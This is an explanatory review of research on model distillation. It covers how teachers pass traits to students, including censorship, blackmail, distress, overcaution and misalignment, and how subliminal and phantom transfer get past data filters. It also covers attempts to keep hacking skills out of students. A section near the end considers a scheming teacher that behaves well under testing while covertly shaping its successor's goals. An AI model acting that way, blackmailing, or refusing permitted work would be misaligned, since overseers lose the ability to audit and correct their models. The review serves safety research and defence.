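Rosser and Lee found stronger evidence for the character account in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples and used several methods, including having another model read every example, to find those most responsible for seven habits, such as giving both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most habits, removing the worst 10% or even 25% of examples worked no better than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like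 "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the student say it less.

The filtering methods worked when Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. The model that read each example found 97% of the reckless ones, and removing the examples it flagged cut the rate of misaligned answers from 19% to zero. Filtering seems to work when the harmful examples are a distinct group, but to fail when a trait is spread throughout the teacher's ordinary writing.

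Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, including a politically liberal lean. Rosser and Lee suspect that the partly trained model already contained an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any assistant-like text brings it out. If they are right, some habits that seem inherited have little to do with the teacher. But this explanation can't account for the blackmail and date confusion in DeepMind's experiment, where different teachers produced different results from the same base model.

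Refusal was the main exception. Training the student on coding examples didn't produce it. Removing the examples that taught it weakened it, and adding them back restored it. A careless filter could therefore remove the habit of refusal, which developers usually want to keep, and leave many of the teacher's bad habits in place.

Rosser and Lee's experiment was small, and it is not a fully independent check because its supervisors were connected with the DeepMind work. It also found, oddly, that removing bold type from the training examples did not reduce the student's use of bold. That result needs repeating, as a reader who tried a quick replication reported that removing bold from better-chosen examples did reduce it.

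### A censored teacher with uncensored students

CTGT's July 2026 study of DeepSeek V4 Flash suggests the opposite. Yu and colleagues also tested whether their GPT-OSS-120B student had inherited censorship along with the financial reasoning.

They wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, to test whether a model avoids difficult subjects in general or only China's. For example, DeepSeek's model blamed the famine during the Great Leap Forward on bad weather and mismanagement, and declined to give a death toll. Asked about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation, and gave a death toll of three to five million.

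Four models from different American companies rated each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. On the 76 most political pairs, DeepSeek's model scored 45 points higher on the Chinese subjects than on the matching non-Chinese ones. The gap for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 afterwards, effectively no change. The student described the forced collectivisation and inflated grain quotas that its teacher had left out.

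CTGT, which sells models to financial firms, has a commercial interest here too. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* points out that the finding strengthens the case for American companies to use cheap Chinese models, or at least distil from them. The headline is slightly misleading, since CTGT trained a student that never acquired any censorship, rather than removing it from DeepSeek's model. CTGT has published the questions, the scoring code and the models, so others can check its work.

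The result is probably right for the case it covers, but that case differs from Conmy's in both the training data and the student model. CTGT's student learned only from financial reasoning, while Conmy's saw prompts on all kinds of subjects. Early follow-up work suggests that general political material may be what transfers the censorship, and finance problems contain little such material. CTGT's student, GPT-OSS-120B, was also a finished assistant that already answered political questions openly, whereas Conmy's student, a small Llama base model, had to learn from Qwen how to be an assistant.

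The student's starting point may matter even when the training is broad. Casademunt and colleagues considered using the 70-billion-parameter Llama student of DeepSeek-R1 in their tests, but dropped it because it stated far fewer falsehoods than R1. That student had learned from R1's answers on many subjects, but like GPT-OSS-120B, it started out as a finished, uncensored assistant. The comparison comes from preliminary work without published figures, so it is only weak evidence.

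We can't conclude that finished assistants are immune to a teacher's habits, because Nemotron was one too and it learned to blackmail, while the Qwen base model didn't. Narrow training on top of a settled character may leave a student's politics unchanged, but a developer who uses one teacher for most of a new model's SFT is probably in a position closer to Conmy's or DeepMind's. CTGT tested only censorship, so its student could have picked up other habits from DeepSeek.

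### Good dispositions pass on too

Inheritance is useful when the teacher behaves well. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios to train one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it do its job, and another copy to avoid the risk. Both copies and the original model then answered the same questions, mostly in science and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, and none of the training examples contained a harmful request or a refusal.

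The students were tested on workplace decisions where the most effective action might hurt someone. The table gives the share of these cases in which each model avoided the harm.

| Model tested | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, taught with text | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, taught with text | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
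| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, on-policy | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

With text, the good disposition passed on about as clearly as the bad one. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher were more careful than students of the original teacher and than they themselves had been before training. They were also somewhat overcautious, turning down more actions that put only property at risk. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen used a Mistral model as the teacher, and one of its three students showed hardly any difference.

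The students showed no consistent pattern on tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests, whichever teacher they had. A student can therefore become more careful in its own decisions without becoming more likely to refuse a dangerous request, so a developer has to test the two separately.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports similarly mixed effects in students of reasoning models. Under one attack meant to extract private information, the students leaked it 50% of the time, compared with 97% for ordinary assistants. But with harmless prompts, the students agreed with stereotypes more often (10.5% against 4.9%). The paper compares the students with ordinary assistants, not with their teachers, so some of these differences may come from learning to reason at length rather than from the teachers' habits.

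A student can also pick up its teacher's working habits, though sometimes only superficially. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student trained on Claude's attempts to fix software. The student used every type of action its teacher did, but relied more heavily on a few of them. Only about a fifth of the teacher's specific patterns of tool use appeared in the student's work. That share was nearly the same when the student succeeded (20.4%) as when it failed (19.3%), so closer imitation made little difference to success.

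### What on-policy distillation passes on

In Tang and Yen's on-policy experiments, the student picked up the teacher's disposition even though it never saw any text the teacher wrote. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the harm-avoiding teacher added almost nothing compared with the original teacher.

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), researchers instructed a teacher to answer science questions only in Spanish. Its student started answering in Spanish after training on the teacher's text, but not after on-policy distillation with the reverse KL divergence.

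The two results are consistent because a student that never writes in Spanish produces no Spanish for the teacher to reward, while almost any student sometimes accepts a risk and sometimes avoids it, so the teacher's scores can change how often it does each. On-policy distillation probably gives some protection against habits that are completely new to the student, but much less against changes in how often the student does something it already does. Many worrying dispositions would show up as such changes.

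### Correcting an inherited trait

Replacing answers works better than deleting them in both DeepMind's and Conmy's experiments, but the new answers need to come from a different model. Tang and Yen instead had other models paraphrase the teachers' answers. In every combination they tested, students of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more careful than students of the harm-accepting one. A paraphrase keeps the original reasoning and much of the wording, so it presumably preserves much of the teacher's influence.

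The model that paraphrases a teacher's answers can also influence the student. Compared with its behavior before training, the Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm 14.5 points less often when a Mistral model paraphrased the original teacher's answers, and 18.6 points more often when IBM's Granite paraphrased the same answers. The paraphrasing model therefore acts as another teacher, and its habits also need testing.

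Replacement also depends on knowing which prompts matter. For false denials about China, the relevant questions are easy to guess. The link between role-play and blackmail was much less obvious, and the DeepMind team found it only after noticing that one part of the Olmo data had a large effect. A developer can't look for such a link without first knowing that the student has the trait.

Once a developer can measure a trait, a little more training may reduce it. Soligo and colleagues had Gemma answer puzzles with added words of reassurance, then paired 280 of its distressed answers with calm ones. Training it to prefer the calm answers cut highly distressed responses from 35% to 0.3%, and its mathematics and reasoning scores did not fall. They still recommend preventing the problem earlier in training, because in a more capable model this kind of training might hide the distress without removing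 its cause.

Tang and Yen had less success with the same technique. Training on general safety preferences made both Qwen2.5-7B students more careful, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm in only 39% of cases, against 52% for the student of the original. Granite's students also still differed, at 66% and 73%. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples made the students much less careful, and all four avoided harm in 8% of cases or fewer. It is therefore risky for a developer to assume that a final round of safety training will erase whatever the teacher passed on.

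### Unreleased teachers

The main teachers in these experiments were public models. Anyone could query Gemini 3.1 Pro when DeepMind ran its study, and anyone can download the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek teachers. Tang and Yen's altered teachers were private, but they were lightly modified copies of public models. There seems to be no published controlled test with a large teacher that a company has kept private. The training works the same way whether or not the teacher is public, so the findings should broadly apply to unreleased teachers, though a much more capable teacher could pass on habits that these tests don't cover.

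Distress in Google's models may be an example of an inherited habit. Soligo and colleagues found high levels of it in both Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in no models from other developers. Gemma 3's teacher is unidentified. If it was a Gemini model, it could have passed the distress on, but shared data or training methods would explain the resemblance just as well. DeepMind's June study also doesn't identify the model that wrote Gemini 3 Flash's original SFT answers.

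The closest documented case involves a trivial habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to the reward used to train a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT had offered. The reward happened to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also spread to answers written without that personality.

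OpenAI reuses answers that models write during training as SFT examples for later models, and it found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't identify the models that wrote them. Some may have been training versions that the public never saw, which would make them unreleased teachers in the broad sense. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This wasn't a controlled test, and GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning may have contributed.

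OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

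## Traits passed on through data that does not mention them

In the experiments on Gemini and Gemma, the students learned from ordinary prose, so faint traces of a trait could have slipped past the filters. A student can also pick up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, such as lists of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported and named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. It is strongest when teacher and student start as the same model. Many specialist teachers share a starting point with their student, but Behemoth and Maverick did not.

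### The number experiments

Researchers make the teacher by giving a copy of an ordinary chatbot a trait, usually with an instruction such as "You love owls". They ask the teacher thousands of times to continue a list of random numbers, and discard any answer that isn't purely numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the chatbot, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal. They also train a control student on numbers from an unmodified copy, to check whether training on numbers alone changes the answer.

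In Cloud and colleagues' best-known test, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12% of the time before training and about 60% afterwards. Students could also pick up misalignment from a teacher. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it misbehave much more widely, and filtered its output before training students on it. A student of this teacher gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Teachers could pass on traits through code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

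The effect almost disappeared when the teacher and student models had different origins. Draganov, Dur and colleagues note in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that Qwen picked up almost nothing from data written by GPT-4o.

An independent replication found the same effect, but inconsistently. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, had each teacher write 30,000 lists, kept 10,000 and repeated the training with five random seeds. Qwen2.5-7B showed a strong effect, Gemma 3 4B a weaker one and Ministral 8B almost none. After learning from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But after learning from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers, it named those animals less often than the control did. The training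 also reduced the share of clean answers to the question from 99% to about half among students of the animal-loving teachers.

A preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions can also pass from teacher to student through data that does not mention it. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports this transfer in seven of eight models, though the shift ranged from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

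### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect the effect. Let θ₀ be the parameters that teacher and student both start with. The teacher has since moved to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of its change and ε is a small positive number that sets the size. Let f(θ) be the outputs of a model with parameters θ on the training inputs, written as one long list of numbers. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to reduce its squared error in imitating the teacher:

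L(θ) = ½ ‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + εΔ)‖²

The double bars give the length of a list of numbers, treated as a vector. When parameters change only slightly, outputs change almost in proportion. The matrix J records, at θ₀, how much each output changes for a tiny change in each parameter. The teacher's outputs therefore differ from the student's by about εJΔ, and the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction that increases it fastest, is about −εJᵀJΔ. Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. One step of gradient descent goes against the gradient, so with a learning rate of η the student moves by

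δ = ηεJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with Δ is positive if the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, and negative if it moves away:

Δ · δ = ηε ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ηε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves partly towards the teacher unless JΔ is zero, meaning the change to the teacher didn't affect its outputs on these inputs. The subject of the inputs doesn't enter the calculation. If training the teacher to favour owls changes the numbers it produces even slightly, imitating those numbers moves the student towards the teacher's new parameters.

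But a student can move towards its teacher's parameters without acquiring the trait. Suppose the models have two parameters, Δ is (1, 1), and there is a single training output with J = (2, 1). Then JΔ = 3, and the student's step is ηε × (6, 3), which has a positive inner product with Δ. Suppose also that a model's fondness for owls falls by 1 per unit of the first parameter and rises by 1.5 per unit of the second. The teacher's change raised its fondness for owls by 0.5ε, but the student's step lowers the student's by 1.5ηε.

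Cloud and colleagues' theorem implies that the student's first small step increases the trait if the teacher acquired it in one small gradient step. The teacher's step points in the direction that increases the trait fastest, so any small step that has a positive inner product with it also increases the trait. Real teachers are trained over thousands of steps, often with several goals at once. The theorem also doesn't cover the student's later steps or say how large the effect will be. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the pull towards the teacher lasted over many steps, but they tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

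The argument requires the student and teacher to share a starting point. Without one, the student's outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and imitation acts on all of these differences together. If the models have different sizes, the student can't move in the direction Δ at all.

### The challenge from adapter rank

Most of these experiments don't retrain the whole student. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that freezes each of the model's weight matrices W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

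W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its scale. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect depends heavily on this rank and on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about a favourite animal. The table shows how often it did so after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher.

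| System prompt | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the model as Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Names the model as Claude | 46.0% | 65.6% | 74.4% | 56.5% | 14.4% |
| Nonsense text | 8.8% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 5.3% | 8.2% |

The effect vanished with full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters. It also largely vanished when the system prompts in training and testing differed. A student trained and tested as "ChatGPT" mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers at rank 8, but in only 0.9% when the test prompt called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues also removed most of the effect by switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings.

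Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, likewise saw no subliminal learning from full fine-tuning in three models. But two later results count against the stronger claim that LoRA causes the effect. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, produced it at every rank and with full fine-tuning by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also produced it with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small open model.

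Subliminal trait transfer doesn't require LoRA, so a developer can't rule it out just by retraining all of a model's parameters. Small changes of setting can still remove the effect. A post on measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices calls it "very brittle" and adds that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a given training run will pass on.

### Where the trait is in the data

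A teacher that loves owls and one that loves lions would write the same digits at most positions in a list of numbers, but different ones at a few. Schrodi and colleagues called those few positions divergence tokens. Nief and colleagues report that when Schrodi's group excluded them from training, the trait was no longer passed on. A filter that looks for meaning can't find these positions, because a 4 in place of a 6 has no apparent connection to owls.

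Blank and colleagues explain how a student trained on digits picks up the teacher's preference for owls. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. This shift makes the model talk about owls and also slightly changes the digits it writes. A student with the same internals can best reproduce those digits by learning the same shift, so it acquires the preference for owls too. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. When an animal's vector failed to change the original model's preferences, the student generally didn't acquire a preference for that animal either.

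This would also explain why the trait rarely passes between unrelated models. The link between the direction for owls and a particular digit arises by chance from one model's parameters, and another model has different links. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested the idea by adding the same random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student. The noise made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas it should have weakened the effect if the trait depended on meaningful associations.

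The accidental patterns that pass on a trait can be quite simple. Tang and colleagues measured how often a biased Pythia teacher used each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Students trained on these lists acquired 40–92% of the preference that the teacher's real lists produced. In OLMo, another model family, the figure was only 5–36%, so the order and context of the numbers probably matter more there.

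Students often acquire a slightly different trait from their teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for particular cities, animals and colours, then measured how much each student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers rose. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". The teacher's own trait gained the most in only 222 of 900 cases. In 508 cases, something from the same group, such as another shade of the same hue, gained more than the teacher's trait. A developer that tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss most of the change. All the students started from the same model as their teachers, so these figures don't cover transfer between different models.

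### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues showed that the original rule, that teacher and student must share a starting point, is too strict. They trained thousands of small students on numbers and counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
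|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

More students beat every control than chance would explain, so something passes between different models, but usually very little. A few students gained far more, up to 61 points in the third row. However, many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between different models than within the same model.

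On-policy distillation gave a clearer result, even with animal references screened out of the student's text. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. This method also needed far fewer distinct texts. Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the full effect from a few hundred, each used many times, while *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations with sampled text usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

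The trait was less hidden in this case than the clean text suggests. Teachers with a preference for bears put bear-related words among their ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When the researchers removed animal names from the probabilities a student learned from, transfer from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one almost stopped, while transfer fell sharply but continued when teacher and student were the same model. So between different models, most of the preference probably passed through the teacher's probabilities for animal words, which a developer could see by inspecting the probabilities but not by inspecting the text alone.

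Prose can transfer a trait between models much more readily than numbers can. Draganov and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 to feel warmly about a subject such as Ronald Reagan, Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had them answer general questions briefly. They then removed every answer in which a keyword search or another model found a sign of the subject. Student models from several families, including GPT-4.1 and OLMo, still picked up the attachment from the remaining answers. The researchers called this phantom transfer.

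Further filtering and paraphrasing reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. When Gemma 3 was the teacher and Reagan the subject, GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers after the researchers had removed a random tenth of the data. The rate was still 64% after a judge instructed exactly what to look for had filtered the data, and 60% after another model had paraphrased every answer.

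There are good reasons to doubt that this is the same effect as in the number experiments. A prose answer can suggest Britain without mentioning it, for instance by saying "bin liners" where an American would say "trash bags". The judge caught that example, but many subtler word choices could also suggest Britain, and any model trained on enough English would associate them with it. Draganov and colleagues themselves suggest such shared associations as a possible explanation. They also found that teachers controlled by a steering vector passed on the attachment less well than teachers given an instruction, which doesn't fit easily with Blank and colleagues' account.

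Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found that the filtered answers look innocent individually, but thousands of them together contain traces of the hidden subject. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a normal model's answers, and averaged the result over the whole dataset. When they had clean answers from the same teacher, a word related to the hidden subject was among the 20 closest matches to that average 97% of the time, with 7% false alarms. Without access to the teacher, they succeeded 57% of the time, with 11% false alarms.

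Phantom transfer therefore looks more like a student picking up a character from many small clues, as in the DeepMind trait studies, than like a preference for owls passing through random digits. The trait can reach a student from any model family, but a developer who compares the whole dataset with a clean one has a fair chance of noticing it. Jürß and Liò tested this method only on datasets in which every answer came from a biased teacher, so it may work less well on ordinary training data.

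### What this means for actual teachers

The number experiments give little reason to worry about a large teacher and a small student trained separately, such as Behemoth and Maverick. Their parameters don't correspond, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the measured effects between models of different sizes are mostly small. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy tests, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. If Maverick picked up habits from Behemoth, it more likely did so through meaningful text and probabilities. Developers sometimes build a student from parts of its teacher to improve distillation, and such a student could be more susceptible to this kind of transfer.

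Specialist teachers are a more serious case, because the theorem's main condition usually holds for them, at least roughly. The student also trains on the teachers' probabilities, which convey a trait with much less data than sampled text does. A coding specialist that learned a bad habit during reinforcement learning might pass it on through ordinary mathematics problems.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a full production pipeline. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It made misaligned teachers by training copies of open assistants, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on harmful responses in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice. Students that started from the original, well-behaved assistant then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts.

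The students became misaligned even with on-policy distillation, where they wrote all the text themselves. The effect was stronger than when they imitated the teacher's text, and about as strong as when they matched its full probabilities on that text. Switching the prompts, for instance to mathematics problems, changed how much misalignment passed on. Where it showed up most depended on the teacher. For example, a teacher trained to give harmful advice had the largest effect on the student's advice, even on other subjects.

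This is decent evidence that a specialist could pass on misalignment to a student with the same starting point. But the researchers deliberately made their teachers misaligned, trained small adapters instead of whole models, and used one teacher at a time. A production specialist is more likely to have a milder fault, and the other specialists could counteract it. Askin and colleagues found that learning from a well-behaved teacher restored a misaligned student's alignment, which suggests that the order of teachers may matter.

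If a developer averages the specialists' parameters, the trait needs no hidden route. Averaging k specialists, each of which has moved from θ₀ by its own εΔᵢ, gives

θ₀ + (ε/k)(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ)

A model merged from ten specialists contains a tenth of each specialist's change, including the unwanted part. A tenth may be too little to affect behaviour, unless several specialists acquired the same unwanted trait.

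A developer can test each specialist before using it, but should not rely on that alone. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with almost equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the preference had appeared in each teacher's own training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to look for traits that nobody thought to test for. The developer has one teacher write several unrelated datasets, trains a separate copy of the same base model on each, and looks for a change that all the copies share. Because the datasets teach different things, a shared change may reveal something about the teacher itself.

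### A teacher that shapes its successor on purpose

In all of these experiments, people chose the trait. The owl-loving teacher didn't choose its output to make a student love owls, and it had no information about a student. A sufficiently capable model might infer that its output will train the next model and choose that output to give the next model certain goals. There seems to be no public evidence that any production model has done this.

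Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview for both coding and data generation, so it has the opportunity to influence both the data and the software that processes it. Anthropic's risk update rates the risk as very low, partly because Mythos Preview behaved well in testing. That is reasonable evidence unless the model is trying to hide something, in which case it is weaker.

Deliberate shaping of a student model calls for different safeguards from accidental transfer. A teacher that passes on a habit by accident normally shows the habit itself, so testing the teacher can reveal it. A teacher that shapes its student deliberately could behave perfectly in tests and leave evidence only in the data it writes. Filtering that data is a poor defence on its own, since Draganov and colleagues' filters failed even when given a full description of what to look for.

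A scheming teacher would also have difficulty giving its successor a precise goal through meaningless data. Researchers with full control of the experiment still can't predict which traits will pass on, and often get a neighbouring trait or none. The teacher would face the same problem, probably without being able to run the experiment first. Slightly biasing its ordinary prose, or its judgements of a student's answers, would be simpler and would not depend on the teacher and student sharing a starting point.

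Draganov and colleagues recommend keeping records of where training data came from, examining whole datasets instead of single examples, and auditing the student after training. In their audits, direct questions about preferences raised suspicion in every test of students with an ordinary attachment, but also in 30% of tests of an unmodified Gemma 3. The questions worked much less well when the student showed its attachment only in certain contexts. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished either kind of student from the unmodified model. A developer can also use a more trusted model to write part of the data, then check whether students of the two teachers differ. This works even if nobody can find anything wrong with the text, but it requires extra training runs, and the trusted model may be less capable.

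## Keeping chosen capabilities out of the student

A developer chooses which questions a teacher answers and which of its answers the student trains on. In principle, a company could have a dangerous internal model teach its public models mathematics, coding and office work, but not how to break into computers. Developers and researchers have tried several versions of this idea, but in most of them the student still learned at least part of the unwanted skill.

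### Leaving the subject out

The simplest approach is to leave the dangerous subject out of the student's training. The developer removes the prompts and documents that cover it, usually with a classifier, and trains the student on the rest.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, launched the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3%.

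The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, though they doubled the share of tasks the model failed and left it slightly behind DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7%. Moonshot arguably achieved its narrow aim of not advancing the frontier of open models, but it still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

One likely reason is that the cuts came late. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. The base had probably already been trained on a lot of text about computer security. Training on programming and other long tasks would then have made the model better at hacking, even without any hacking tasks. OpenAI saw a similar effect in the student it trained on full reasoning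 from coding and defensive work.

Moonshot has not named a teacher for K3.1 Pro, so this is evidence about filtering training data in general. K3 may have been trained by distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, later found that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that training on Fable's outputs could explain the gap, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with attacks, so the copied data would contain few answers to them.

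If that is right, K3 picked up general ability from its teacher without much of the teacher's hacking skill. But this is only a guess. Moonshot may have worked less on security tasks, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored even lower, at 24.4%. Within about three months, further training seems to have supplied much of what K3 lacked, judging by K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's own test.

Filtering works much better when it starts in pretraining and the target is specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data. The resulting models completed statements about the subject no better than chance, but lost little general ability. They also largely resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, since a mostly harmless document can contain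 a few dangerous lines. *DETER* (2026) notes that this method becomes more effective as models get larger, but less effective if the developer starts it later in training.

The developer also has to decide how much to remove, because a broader filter catches more dangerous text but also removes more useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) illustrates this with a model trained on Wikipedia that was meant not to learn biology. The narrow filter removed only the biology articles, while the broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The paper's alternative keeps all the text but lets the biology articles change only a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. This removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, and it worked better when articles were wrongly labelled.

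### What an unfiltered teacher can still pass on

This filtering applies only to the text. In distillation the student also learns from the teacher, which may have learned the material the developer removed. The teacher's soft targets could still teach the subject to the student, as they did in Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment, where the student learned to recognize 3s without seeing any in training.

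A skill can even pass through text on unrelated subjects. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) invented a task that no model could have seen before, in which a small random neural network turns four whole numbers into four others. They trained a copy of an open Qwen model, the teacher, on 50,000 examples until it predicted the results well. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions. The researchers discarded any text that contained digits or words from the task, and removed those tokens from the teacher's probabilities. They then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model to match the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position.

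The student learned part of the task. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best simple linear formula. The original model almost never answered in the right format. When the student was trained on the teacher's text alone, it learned the format but none of the skill.

Training on text alone strengthened a skill the model already had. The original Qwen model counted letters in a phrase correctly 27.3% of the time. A student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions got 59.8% right, while the teacher got 95.2%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same questions, didn't improve.

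These are toy skills, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the training settings. In each case the teacher and student started as the same model, which is often true of specialist teachers and their students. A company that gives an internal copy of its model extra training in hacking, then uses that copy to teach harmless subjects, can't assume that harmless prompts will keep all of the hacking skill out of the student. The risk seems greatest when the student already has part of the skill and when it learns from the teacher's probabilities.

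### Removing the skill from the teacher first

A developer could instead try to remove the skill from the teacher before distillation, an approach called unlearning. The usual methods fine-tune the model to perform badly on examples of the unwanted skill while performing as before on everything else. They need little computation, but they mostly hide the skill rather than remove it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of related text can quickly bring the knowledge back.

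*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) argues that distillation can make unlearning last. The unlearned skill remains in the teacher's parameters but no longer affects its outputs. A student that starts from random parameters learns only from those outputs, so it cannot copy the skill.

The researchers first tested whether training a model to match another's outputs is enough to remove a skill. They started with one model that had learned English and Korean, and another, the oracle, that had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages until the two behaved almost identically, and trained a randomly initialised model to imitate the oracle too. Then they taught all three Korean. The formerly bilingual model recovered it quickly, while the new student learned about as slowly as the oracle. Two models can therefore give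 nearly the same answers but differ greatly in how easily someone could restore a missing skill.

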